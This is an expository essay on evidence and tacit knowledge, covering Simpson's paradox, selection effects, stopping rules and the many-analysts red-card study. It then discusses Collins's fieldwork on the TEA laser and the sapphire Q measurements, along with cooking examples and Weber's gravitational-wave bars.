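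Good was responding to a puzzle about confirmation associated with the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All crows are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-crows", so if instances always support generalisations, a white shoe supports the claim that all crows are black. Hempel replied in *The White Shoe* (1967) that Good had not refuted the principle. It concerned only the statement that some object is a crow and is black, considered without any other information, whereas Good had added the numbers of birds in each world and the way somebody picked one. Hempel was right about what his principle covered, but nobody judges a real claim without other information. An ornithologist always knows something about how she came across a bird, and once she uses that knowledge, she can't rely on the principle to work out whether the bird supports the claim or counts against it.

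Likelihood ratios also apply to evidence that no journal would print. In *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a police commissioner who tells a friend in confidence that a certain man runs the city's organised crime. A court would not convict on this basis, but the friend would be foolish to insult the man, because the commissioner is much more likely to say this if it is true than if it is false.

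An expert's unexplained hunch can also be evidence. Suppose a biologist distrusts 60% of the results that later fail and 20% of those that hold up. Her distrust has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of failure, whether or not she can give a reason for it. So we can apply Bayes' rule to tacit knowledge. But to do so, somebody has to know roughly how often her hunches are right, and she may never have kept count.

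### The kidney stones

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, compared several ways of removing kidney stones. Two of them were open surgery and a keyhole operation, in which the surgeon works through a small puncture. They counted a treatment as successful if, after three months, the stones had gone or were smaller than 2 millimetres. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and the keyhole operation in 83%. But the comparison comes out differently when one separates the patients by the size of their stones:

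| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Keyhole operation | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than the keyhole operation for both small and large stones, but worse overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Each overall rate is an average of the rates for small and large stones, weighted by the number of patients with each. Three-quarters of the patients who had open surgery had large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with less than a quarter of those who had the keyhole operation. The online essay *Confounding* explains that doctors tried to avoid open surgery and its complications except for patients with very large stones.

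Stone size is therefore a confounder, something that influences both which treatment patients get and how well they do. To estimate what would happen if every patient had the same operation, one can apply each operation's success rates to the whole group of 700 patients, of whom 51% had small stones:

- Open surgery: 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49 ≈ 83%
- Keyhole operation: 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49 ≈ 78%

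Each operation now has the figure that the other had before. But this calculation is right only if stone size influenced the choice of operation, and it would be wrong if the same numbers had arisen in a different way.

*A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) includes such a story. Suppose the two groups of patients were alike before surgery, and the columns showed whether patients developed an infection after the operation rather than the size of their stones. Open surgery would still have the higher success rate among both infected and uninfected patients. But 75% of the patients who had open surgery would have caught an infection, compared with 23% of the others, and infected patients do worse. Adjusting for infection would hide much of the harm that open surgery did. Since a patient choosing an operation can't also choose to stay uninfected,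 she should go by the overall figures and have the keyhole operation.

The table is identical in both stories, so no statistical test on it could show which one is true, even with a million patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives a more realistic example of the second kind. Birth control pills can promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which causes clots. Researchers who want to know the pill's overall effect on clots should not analyze pregnant and non-pregnant women separately, because preventing pregnancy is part of what the pill does.

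*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives a general test for such cases, the back-door criterion. After drawing a causal diagram, the researcher should compare patients within groups, such as those with small stones, if the grouping variable meets two conditions. The treatment must not affect the variable, and the variable must block every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment. Stone size meets both conditions, but infection fails the first because the treatment affects it.

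Pearl also offers an explanation of why the reversal surprises people so much. They are sure that no drug could be bad for men and bad for women but good for people in general, and he proves that they are right as long as the drug doesn't change the proportions of men and women. Their mistake is to treat a difference in success rates as the drug's effect. If Pearl is correct, people with no training already have something close to the right rule, but they apply it to figures that measure something else. Dong, Cai and Zhao argue in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that confounding cannot account for every case of the paradox, so his explanation may not cover all of them.

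Reversals are also fairly rare. According to the encyclopedia, simulations suggest that they occur in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. In the 2017 paper's simulation of a million randomly generated simple causal models, the correlation had the opposite sign to the true effect in about 12%. Both figures depend heavily on how one generates the examples. Still, a doctor who always trusted the overall success rates might be right about most treatments, and her experience would give her little reason to look for the exceptions.

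### Correlations that come from selection

Two things can be correlated even if neither affects the other and they have no common cause. Pearl's simplest example uses two coins. Normally, the result of one toss is no guide to the other. But suppose someone who has seen both coins reports that at least one landed tails. If the first coin is heads, the second must be tails. If the first is tails, the second could still be either. The report makes each coin informative about the other because it rules out one of the four possible results, two heads.

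A journal can do the same thing to research. Suppose researchers submit 1,000 papers. Half are surprising, and half of both the surprising and the unsurprising papers are careful. The editor rejects the 250 papers that are neither careful nor surprising and prints the rest. Half of the 500 surprising papers in the journal are careful, but all 250 unsurprising ones are, because the editor rejected the others.

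A regular reader of this journal might come to feel suspicious of surprising papers. She would be right, because surprise is a valid cue to carelessness among the papers it publishes, and she could learn the cue without ever thinking about how the editor chooses them. But she would be wrong to conclude that chasing surprising ideas makes researchers careless, or to use the cue on new submissions if she became an editor, because it is worthless there. The feedback she got from reading was accurate, but it came only from papers the editor had already selected.

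Sometimes people select themselves. Arizona, which has one of the driest climates in the United States, once had the country's largest share of deaths from tuberculosis. Dry air was good for tuberculosis patients, and many of them had moved there.

Analysts can also create a selection effect by accident, because adjusting for a common effect of two things is a way of selecting on it. Adjusting for more variables therefore does not always make a study more reliable. If someone studied all 1,000 papers and "controlled for publication", she would find the editor's correlation between surprise and carelessness, although the full set of papers contains none.

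### Testing more than one assumption at a time

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a theory in isolation. To predict what an instrument will read, a physicist needs both the theory and auxiliary hypotheses, such as that the instrument works, the sample is pure and nothing else is affecting the result. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the auxiliary hypotheses is false, but the physicist can't tell which by logic alone. This is why Strevens's Professor Capulet could keep her theory of heat after an unwelcome result.

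Bayes' rule shows how much difference the auxiliary hypotheses make. Suppose a physicist is 90% sure of a theory and 70% sure that her detector works. For simplicity, suppose also that a certain reading will appear if the theory is true and the detector works, and not otherwise. The reading doesn't appear. This had a 30% chance of happening if the theory is true, because the detector might be broken, and was certain to happen if the theory is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.3, and the odds on the theory fall from 9:1 to 2.7:1, or a probability of 73%. She should mostly blame the detector, since the probability that it works has fallen from 70% to 19%.

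Suppose she had first tested the detector on several samples whose properties she already knew, and had become 99% sure that it worked. The same missing reading would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.01, and the probability that the theory is true would fall from 90% to about 8%. Because she had tested the detector, the missing reading would be strong evidence against the theory rather than weak evidence.

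Spescha (2026), in *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences*, argues that some sciences are much better placed than others to do this. Spescha, an economist at ETH Zurich, compares people who handle physical apparatus with people who analyse social data on a computer. Laboratory scientists usually depend on more auxiliary hypotheses than data analysts do, but many of these concern objects that they can take apart and test one at a time. They can calibrate an instrument on something familiar, or check it against another instrument based on a different principle. They can poke a specimen under a microscope and see whether the image changes as it should. If vibration or stray heat affects the reading, they can often build something to keep it out. When the physicist Stanley Livingston tested the first cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, he varied the magnetic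 field and saw a repeatable jump in the current that was too sharp to be noise.

A sociologist working with survey data also makes many assumptions when she decides which answers to discard, how to code a job and which variables to adjust for. She can test a few of them, for example by checking that the records are consistent or seeing whether her result survives a different choice. But she usually has no effect of known size to calibrate her method against. She can create artificial data with a known effect, but then she has to assume that the real data resemble them.

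Repeating a laboratory experiment produces new data, which helps to expose errors, whereas running another analysis on a fixed set of data gives a researcher another chance to find a result by luck. If there is no real effect, a researcher who tries twenty independent analyses has a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 0.05 level.

Spescha argues that students in a laboratory learn by reproducing well-established results, so they find out when they have made a mistake and gradually get a feel for whether an experiment is working. A student who copies a landmark study in social science can't be sure that its result was true, so she may only become more confident in a convention. Spescha writes that the social sciences "can sometimes create illusory expertise". In a second paper, *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress* (2026), he adds that the difference lies in what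 scientists study and how they can test it, so the scientists themselves are not to blame.

His explanation is plausible, but he may exaggerate the difference between the natural and social sciences. His evidence on the natural sciences comes mainly from philosophers' accounts of laboratory work, many of which concern famous successes, while his evidence on the social sciences comes more from studies designed to measure their failings. He also admits many exceptions. Small samples have led to unreliable results in laboratory biology, while psychologists can rerun their experiments. Modern particle physics depends so much on simulation and data analysis that it shares some of the social sciences' problems. Even in a laboratory, calibration requires a known result, and without one, scientists may face the experimenter's regress. His argument is therefore more convincing as an account of two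 kinds of work than as a ranking of disciplines.

### Twenty-nine analyses of the same red cards

Several research projects have measured how much analysts' assumptions matter by giving many analysts the same data. In the best known, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had played under during their careers. Two people who did not know the research question had rated skin tone from photographs, which were available for 1,586 players.

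The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between players with very light and very dark skin. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. If a player with very light skin had a 4 in 1,000 chance of a red card in a match, the chance for a player with very dark skin would be 3.6 in 1,000 under the lowest estimate, 5.2 under the median and 11.6 under the highest. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference in the expected direction and nine found no significant difference. Between them, the teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of variables.

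Of the 61 analysts, 38 had doctorates and 27 had taught an undergraduate statistics course. Yet their level of expertise and their earlier opinions about referees explained little of the differences in their results, and other analysts' ratings of the quality of each analysis did not explain them either. This is a problem for the view that formal training produces agreement. However, no team found a significant difference in the opposite direction, so the teams disagreed more about the size and certainty of the effect than about its direction.

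Sociologists who later reanalysed the data concluded that much of the spread arose because the teams had understood the question in at least four ways. Some teams wanted the plain difference in red cards between dark-skinned and light-skinned players, so they should not have adjusted for anything. Most wanted to know whether referees discriminate, which requires comparing players who are alike in other relevant ways, such as position, because defenders may commit more fouls than forwards. Others looked for whatever combination of variables best predicted red cards, and others deliberately tried unusual methods to see what would turn up.

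Whether to adjust for position, like whether to adjust for infection in the second kidney-stone story, depends on what the analyst wants to know. Goals scored are a worse variable to adjust for, because a player who is sent off has less time to score, so the red card affects the goals. The sociologists settled on the question about discrimination, drew a causal diagram and ran hundreds of versions of the analysis compatible with it. Their results varied much less than those of the 29 teams.

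This supports the claim that an abstraction determines what the data are evidence for. But the sociologists chose the basic assumptions of the analysis themselves and used a computer to vary the details. They showed that results agree fairly well once people accept the same question and a similar causal diagram, but not that 29 independent teams would have drawn similar diagrams.

The problem also arises outside football. Spescha lists similar projects in finance, psychology, ecology, neuroscience and economics, where the most recent appeared in 2025, and reports that analysts' choices led to sizeable differences in their results. The organisers of some of these projects may have picked topics on which experts were especially likely to disagree, which would itself be a selection effect. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reduces this risk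 by using a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. For one claim from each study, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the original data, and other researchers assessed whether their methods were appropriate.

### Whether the reason for stopping matters

People who agree on the data, the question and the causal diagram may still disagree about which formal rule to use, as in the dispute over stopping rules. Suppose the gardener sows twelve of the merchant's seeds one at a time, and nine sprout. She wants to know whether this is evidence that more than half of his seeds will sprout.

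A frequentist statistician asks how often a result at least this good would occur if each seed had a 50% chance of sprouting. If the gardener had planned to sow twelve seeds, the answer is the chance of nine or more sprouting, which is 299/4,096, or 7.3%. If she had planned to keep sowing until three failed, the answer is the chance of needing twelve or more seeds, which is 67/2,048, or 3.3%. By the usual 5% standard, the same result is significant only under the second plan.

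A Bayesian compares how well two hypotheses predict what happened. If three-quarters of the seeds sprout, the likelihood ratio against the hypothesis that half do is

(0.75⁹ × 0.25³) / 0.5¹² ≈ 4.8

The gardener's plan affects only how many orders of successes and failures could have led to this result, which is 220 under one plan and 55 under the other. Under either plan, the number is the same for both hypotheses, so it cancels out when a Bayesian compares them, and her plan makes no difference to the conclusion.

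Frequentists find it alarming to ignore when a researcher chose to stop, because someone who can stop whenever she likes can manufacture a significant result. If she tests her data at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as she finds an effect, her chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. Bayesians reply that the fault lies in significance tests. If the true sprouting rate is one half, the chance of ever reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of three-quarters is at most one in twenty, however long the gardener continues. Frequentists want to limit how often a method misleads people over many uses, while Bayesians want to know how far these particular seeds favour one hypothesis over another, and mathematics can't settle which aim a scientist should have.

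The two sides do agree that the gardener must report all the seeds she sowed, and that it is a mistake to look for faults only when a result is unwelcome. Physicists' measurements of natural constants often stay close to earlier values and move towards the true one in small steps. One reason Spescha mentions is that experimenters stop searching for errors once their result agrees with what they expected, which would be bad practice under either theory.

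### Knowing which rule applies

Someone also has to recognise that a particular case falls under a particular rule, and Ryle's regress implies that no list of further rules could do all of this recognising. In the kidney-stone study, the crucial fact was that doctors had considered stone size when choosing an operation. A statistician could not have learned this from the table, but it would have been obvious to a urologist at one of the hospitals.

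Different studies may need to handle the same measurement differently. A patient's blood pressure might be a reason for giving her a drug, like the size of the stones, or something the drug changes, like the infections. Knowing when a nurse measured it helps, but Pearl shows that this is not always enough. In some diagrams, it is wrong to adjust for a variable even though the treatment could not have affected it, because the variable is a common effect of two other things.

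The urologist might also know about something nobody had recorded. *Confounding* raises the possibility that the availability of an experienced surgeon affected both the choice of operation and its success. If it did, adjusting for it might reverse the result again. Choosing operations at random would have solved the problem, since a coin toss does not depend on who is on duty. Without random allocation, somebody who knows how the hospital works has to realize that the surgeon might matter. She can do that without having heard of the back-door criterion, but she or a colleague will need something like it to decide what to do with the information.

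## Field studies of how laboratory and craft skill is passed on

In the early 1970s, Harry Collins studied physicists who were all trying to build the same new laser. His fieldwork bears on the prediction, drawn from Polanyi and Ryle, that written instructions alone are often not enough.

### The TEA laser

In the late 1960s, many laboratories were trying to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the pressure of the gas. But electricity passing through dense gas tends to form an arc instead of spreading out evenly. Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced that it had solved this problem. Its "transversely excited atmospheric pressure" laser, or TEA laser, used electrical pulses too short for an arc to build up, and sent them across the beam rather than along it. The machine wasn't large or expensive, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another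 in a few days.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the skill of building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971, he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He found them by asking the scientists at each who else was doing it. To check that he hadn't missed any, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through applications for research grants and searched for papers that cited the original ones. These methods found three, four and one of the seven laboratories respectively, and no others. He interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at five North American laboratories that had helped pass on the technique.

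Collins distrusted surveys that ask scientists where they learned something, because people may not notice that they are picking up a skill. He wanted to see for himself who had acquired it. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he recalled that the beam from a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. He had no such test when he visited physicists building gravitational-wave detectors, because they disagreed about what a working detector should register.

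Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Every laboratory that copied the laser successfully had been in contact with one that already had it working, through visits, telephone calls or a scientist who moved between them. He twice heard of people failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser himself. Some people who visited a successful laboratory still failed when they got back, and had to telephone or visit again.

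Collins told Physics Today that one cause of failure was the length of the wire between the top electrode and the capacitor, which stores the charge for each pulse. On a circuit diagram this wire is a line whose length means nothing. The capacitor was big and heavy, so physicists who worked from a diagram naturally stood it on the bench and ran a long lead up to the electrode. Those who had seen a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The TEA laser depends on very rapid pulses, and a longer lead has more inductance, which resists rapid changes in current. The devices built with long leads therefore looked like lasers but didn't work.

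Anyone who knows that the lead must be short can now write that down. This knowledge was tacit only because nobody had realised it needed saying. A visitor could copy the frame without understanding what it was for, and its builders didn't always understand their lasers much better. One developer told Collins that he had four theories of how his laser worked, and that they contradicted one another.

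Personal contact could also pass on mistakes. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the shape had to be very accurate. One British group found the electrodes impossibly difficult to make. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked perfectly well. Collins estimated that the first British group could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the second, but the British universities saw one another as competitors and rarely cooperated.

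Rivalry also makes it harder to say why the written sources failed. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", because those who could do it would then know as much as the authors. Another scientist said that he always told visitors the truth, but not the whole truth. So some of the failures were due to secrecy rather than to the difficulty of putting skill into words. A later article was unusually detailed, with scale drawings, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American group that tried to follow it first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. When Collins wrote, he didn't know whether the group would succeed.

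### The sapphire measurements

Collins's later study of sapphire concerns a measurement that Western physicists could not repeat. A wine glass rings when tapped, but a lump of putty doesn't. Physicists measure this difference with the quality factor, or Q, which is 2π times the energy stored in a vibration divided by the energy lost in each cycle. An object with a high Q rings for a long time with a very pure tone. Its vibrations shrink to half their original size in about 0.22*Q*/*f* seconds, where *f* is the number of vibrations per second.

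For about 20 years, a team led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University had been reporting Q values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Physicists were interested because they needed a high-Q material for the mirrors of new gravitational-wave detectors. But Collins reports that nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷, although groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried. The small crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second. Their vibrations would take about 37 minutes to shrink by half at the Russian value, but less than five minutes at the best Western value.

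To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating with an electric field, then switches the field off and tracks the fading vibrations with a laser. Energy can leak into the thread, its clamp, or the remaining air, and every leak lowers the measured Q. Hardly any honest mistake would raise it. A low reading was therefore only weak evidence against the Russian claim, while a high reading in another laboratory would be strong evidence for it. Western physicists could still wonder whether the Russians had better crystals, perhaps ones grown for military use.

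In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls "Checkhov" then spent a week in Glasgow. They didn't achieve a high Q in either place. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire that he said was good. The Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks, trying 20 ways of hanging it, but got a Q no higher than about 2 × 10⁷. When they told him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said.

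Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire and worked with the Glasgow group for another week. In mid-June they measured a Q of more than 10⁸, the first in the West. They got a similar result with sapphire grown in America, so special Russian crystals alone could not explain the high Q. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. These results were well above earlier Western ones, but still some way below the highest value claimed in Moscow.

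### Five kinds of knowledge

Collins used the sapphire case to illustrate his five kinds of tacit knowledge. He calls them concealed knowledge (details kept back or left out of print), mismatched salience (two groups attending to different things), ostensive knowledge (what people have to show), unrecognised knowledge (habits nobody has noticed) and uncognised knowledge (abilities such as speaking one's native language). Several of the changes that the Glasgow group made after watching Checkhov fit more than one of these categories:

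| | Glasgow's earlier practice | What the group learned from Checkhov | Collins's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Pump out air for about two and a half hours before each run | Pump for half as long, and save the best vacuum for the final measurement | Concealed or mismatched salience |
| Length of thread | Similar to that planned for full-size detectors | As short as possible | Concealed or mismatched salience |
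| Type of thread | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk, with polished tungsten for a final measurement | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised |
| Grease on the thread | Apiezon, a commercial grease | Lard, or grease from human skin | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised |

A published paper is unlikely to mention the pressure that an experimenter uses in practice runs. The Glasgow physicists also had no reason to ask about the length of Checkhov's thread, because they didn't know it mattered. A short thread is less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. The Moscow group had published a diagram of a crystal hanging from a very short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a simplified sketch.

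The Glasgow group already knew that the clamp was important, but they learned how many tiny adjustments it might need only by watching Checkhov. The right amount of grease was also hard to describe. Too much made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. One physicist in the group told Collins that he could more or less tell whether the amount was right from the band of grease the thread left on the crystal. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied the ear method and found that only some of them had suitable skin, so their notebooks came to distinguish "Fred-greased" thread from thread greased by George.

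Collins doesn't think any uncognised knowledge passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups had already learned the common language of physics. Somebody could therefore have written down most of what the Glasgow group learned, once they had noticed it. For example, a reader can learn from Collins's paper that silk works better than piano wire and that practice runs don't need the best vacuum. The amount of grease and the polishing of the tungsten are harder to describe in writing, though perhaps somebody could weigh the grease or photograph the band.

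Nature's editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) simplifies the story by suggesting that the Western researchers solved the mystery when they discovered where the Russians got their grease. Checkhov used lard as readily as grease from his own skin, and a book by the Moscow group, published in English in 1985, had already said that a fatty film such as pork fat was important. Its readers knew about the fat, but not how much it mattered or how much to use.

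The Glasgow group's leader, whom Collins calls "Donald", thought patience was the most important thing they had learned. The group used to accept a figure for Q if several runs in a morning gave the same result, whereas Checkhov might go on making tiny changes for days. Collins suggests that experimenters should also publish how much patience a measurement takes, for example that their first success took 17 months and 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes them about seven runs. A reader who had failed ten times would then know whether to be worried.

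### Trust before success

The Glasgow physicists came to believe the Russian results after only a few days in Moscow, although they saw no high measurements there. They kept believing the results through months of failure, and even after Checkhov admitted giving them the wrong information about the crystal. Donald told Collins that after working with someone for a week, "you either trust them or you don't".

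Donald did have some reasons to trust Checkhov. Checkhov would suggest a small change that improved the reading, or correctly warn that another would make it worse. The group could check these predictions almost at once, so they were good evidence that he understood the apparatus. They were weaker evidence that the Moscow figures were correct, since a person can be very skilled with threads and clamps and still be mistaken about a crystal, as Checkhov had been. Donald was also impressed that Checkhov preferred a quick sandwich to a proper meal and that they had spent 90 hours in the laboratory in a week, which might show dedication but doesn't show that the figures were correct.

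Collins observes that people would treat a similar excuse from someone claiming telepathy as almost a disproof. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a high Q for sapphire didn't conflict with any known law of physics and the usual measurement mistakes lead to low readings. But trust also affected the outcome, because it led the group to keep going. Another physicist told Collins that helium–neon lasers take so much patience to line up that nobody who hadn't heard of one working would believe it could, but "once you know it will go you can do it."

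### Few cases and no controls

Collins didn't choose which laboratories received visits, so those that did may have differed from the others in ways that affected their chances of success. He found twelve main transfers of information about the TEA laser. Six followed earlier exchanges about other equipment, and most of the rest depended on some sort of acquaintance. In one case, a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the laboratory he wanted to learn from. Nearly every laboratory preferred to help people who had something to offer in return. Well-connected and capable groups were therefore more likely to get help, but they might also have been more likely to succeed without it, so their existing ability may be a confounder.

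Collins did not have a proper experiment, which would send randomly chosen laboratories to visit a successful one and give the others the fullest possible written instructions. In the sapphire case, the Glasgow group had practised for another year before succeeding and were using a different crystal, so it is hard to say how much the second visit helped. Personal contact was not always necessary, either. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian result using tungsten wire.

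The laser was also an unusually favourable case, as Collins acknowledged. The field was new, so physicists hadn't learned the relevant skills during their training, and much of what they needed to know was visible in the equipment. In the interview *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), he said he had been lucky to get a "very clean result". He also said he had originally thought of the study in terms of how people learn a language or join a culture, and had added Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" after a referee suggested it.

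Perhaps the greatest difficulty is that everyone now knows how these cases turned out. If sapphire had turned out to have a low Q, the same visits and the same loyalty to Checkhov would look like an example of how physicists talk each other into a mistake. Fieldwork is good for discovering how a skill is passed on, including details a survey would miss, but it is much less helpful to a physicist in January 1999 who has failed 20 times and has to decide whether she lacks a skill or the claim is false.

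### The bread machine

A well-known example in management writing comes from Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi, who described in 1995 how the Japanese company Matsushita developed a home bread-making machine. The designers couldn't get it to knead dough properly. According to *The Nonaka and Takeuchi Knowledge Spiral Model*, a software programmer apprenticed herself to the master baker at the Osaka International Hotel, learned how he kneaded, and explained it to the engineers. But according to strategy+business, several engineers watched the baker and noticed that he gave the dough a special twist. Nonaka and Takeuchi concluded that his tacit knowledge had become explicit and was now part of the machine and its manual.

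In *The bread-making machine*, Collins and Ribeiro (2007) tested this conclusion by making bread with and without a machine and comparing what they had to do. They found that the machine reproduces only the mechanical side of a few of a baker's actions. It works because other people supply the rest, so Collins and Ribeiro call it a "social prosthesis". For example, a baker might adjust his dough to suit a new batch of flour, whereas the owner of a machine buys a standard flour, weighs it according to the manual and decides for herself whether the loaf is good.

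This is a convincing reply to the claim that the machine contains the baker's skill, but it doesn't rule out that he had something to teach that engineers could use. If the story is accurate, the twist was like the short capacitor lead, in that people could describe and build it once they had noticed it. In Collins's later terms, this part of the skill was somatic, while knowing what counts as good bread is collective. The engineers also had quick feedback, because they could tell from bad dough that they hadn't yet copied the right movement.

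### Copper bowls

A cook can teach a method that works and still give the wrong reason for it. French cooks have long beaten egg whites in copper bowls, and an illustration from 1771 shows a boy in a pastry kitchen doing so. Barry-Jester (2016) recounts in *The scientific secret to perfectly foamed eggs* that the food writer Harold McGee first read this advice in Julia Child's work, which explained that copper made the whites more acidic. McGee knew that copper doesn't do this and rejected the advice, but he tried it after seeing the old illustration. The whites took nearly twice as long to foam in copper as in glass, but the foam was firmer and much harder to spoil by overbeating.

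Although McGee had the chemistry right, he had been wrong about the bowl and needed a new explanation. Beating egg whites unfolds their proteins, which form a network around air bubbles. If the proteins form too many bonds with each other, they squeeze out the air and water, and the foam collapses. In a 1984 *Nature* paper, McGee proposed that copper bound to one particular protein and stopped it from unfolding. About ten years later, he noticed that a silver bowl worked too, although silver doesn't bind to that protein. In *Blocking Sulfur Bonds with Copper Bowls*, McGee (2004) suggests instead that both metals bind to sulphur in the proteins, which prevents the strongest kind of bond between proteins.

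Every good meringue made in a copper bowl was evidence that copper worked, but it was equally probable under all three explanations, so two centuries of successful meringues could not favour one over another. The silver bowl was more informative because McGee's two theories made different predictions about it. Similarly, each time the physicist with four theories of his laser switched it on, he found out whether it worked, but not which theory was correct.

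### Searing meat

Many cooks brown meat at a high temperature before cooking it more gently, and many say this seals in the juices. Indiana Public Media (2019) traces the idea to Aristotle, and its modern popularity to the 19th-century German chemist Justus von Liebig, who believed that searing formed a waterproof shell. McGee told Crudele (2010), in *Harold McGee*, that recipe writers adopted the theory almost immediately because Liebig was a prominent chemist, even though it went against tradition. So the mistake began as a scientific theory, and cooks did not correct it through experience.

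Cline, Trowbridge and colleagues (1930), in *How Certain Methods of Cooking Affect the Quality and Palatability of Beef*, roasted ribs of beef in ten ways at an agricultural research station in Missouri. They took each roast out when its centre reached 57°C and measured the weight it had lost through dripping and evaporation. Ribs cooked at a constant 110°C lost 6.8%, while ribs cooked at 110°C and then seared lost 14.2%. This isn't quite a fair test of Liebig's prediction, because a crust that forms at the end can't hold in juices that have already escaped. Ribs seared first and then cooked at 127°C lost 14.0%, while unseared ribs cooked at a constant 125°C in a later series lost only 9.0%. The ribs in the later series came from different animals, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is in the opposite direction from the one Liebig predicted.

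Tasting the meat would not have revealed this. Experienced judges, who didn't know how the meat had been cooked, tried pieces from the middle of each roast. On average, they scored the ribs cooked at 110°C 7.57 for juiciness and the ribs that had first been seared 7.54, though the seared ribs had lost twice as much weight. With the browned outside included, the seared meat might even have seemed juicier. Today I Found Out's *Searing Meat Does Not “Seal in the Juices”* explains that intense flavours make people's mouths water, which they may mistake for juice from the meat.

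Searing meat is still worthwhile because browning improves the flavour, as Davidson (2014) points out in *Searing*. A cook who sears a steak and enjoys it gets good feedback about the method, but almost none about whether searing seals in the juices. She could look for juice on the plate, which McGee thinks is enough to refute the sealing theory, but she has little reason to look when dinner has turned out well.

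Her mistake matters when she uses the explanation to decide something new. If she thinks the crust will keep the juices in, for example, she may assume she can safely leave a roast in the oven longer. When Cline and her colleagues cooked beef at 110°C until its centre reached 70°C instead of 57°C, the loss rose from 6.8% to 10.7%.

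## Failed replications and the appeal to missing skill

The Glasgow physicists kept trusting Moscow's sapphire measurements through months of failing to repeat them, and the measurements turned out to be right. Any scientist whose result others cannot repeat can ask for the same patience by saying that the other laboratory lacks the necessary skill. This is sometimes true, but a scientist who has made a mistake can sincerely say it too, so her colleagues need a way to tell when to accept it.

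### Weber's bars

In 1969, Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity. His detectors were cylindrical aluminium bars about a metre and a half long that weighed more than a tonne. A passing wave should stretch and squeeze a bar very slightly and leave it ringing, and crystals glued around its middle would turn the vibration into an electrical signal. But heat keeps any metal bar vibrating, so a jump in the signal from one bar was weak evidence of a wave. Weber therefore ran one bar in Maryland and another about 1,000 kilometres away, near Chicago, and counted how often both signals jumped at the same time.

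Some of these coincidences would be luck. If each bar jumped 1,000 times a day at random, and Weber counted any two jumps within half a second of each other, he should have expected about twelve a day by chance. He could check this figure by shifting one record in time and counting again. A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light and would reach both bars almost at once, so any coincidences left after the shift would be due to chance. Weber found more coincidences without the shift than with it. He also reported that the excess was greatest when the bars were well placed to pick up waves from the centre of the galaxy.

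Over the next few years, several other groups built their own bars and found no excess. Weber could reply that their detectors differed from his in ways that mattered. Physicists also doubted him because waves as strong as he reported would have meant that the galaxy was losing mass at an implausibly high rate.

Collins began studying these physicists in 1972, soon after his work on the TEA laser. They faced a problem that the laser builders had not. To tell whether a detector was good, they had to know whether there were gravitational waves strong enough to detect, but they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he explained that a scientist can't know whether a replication refutes a finding without knowing that it was done adequately. He said "the argument can go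 on forever" because experimental skill is largely tacit.

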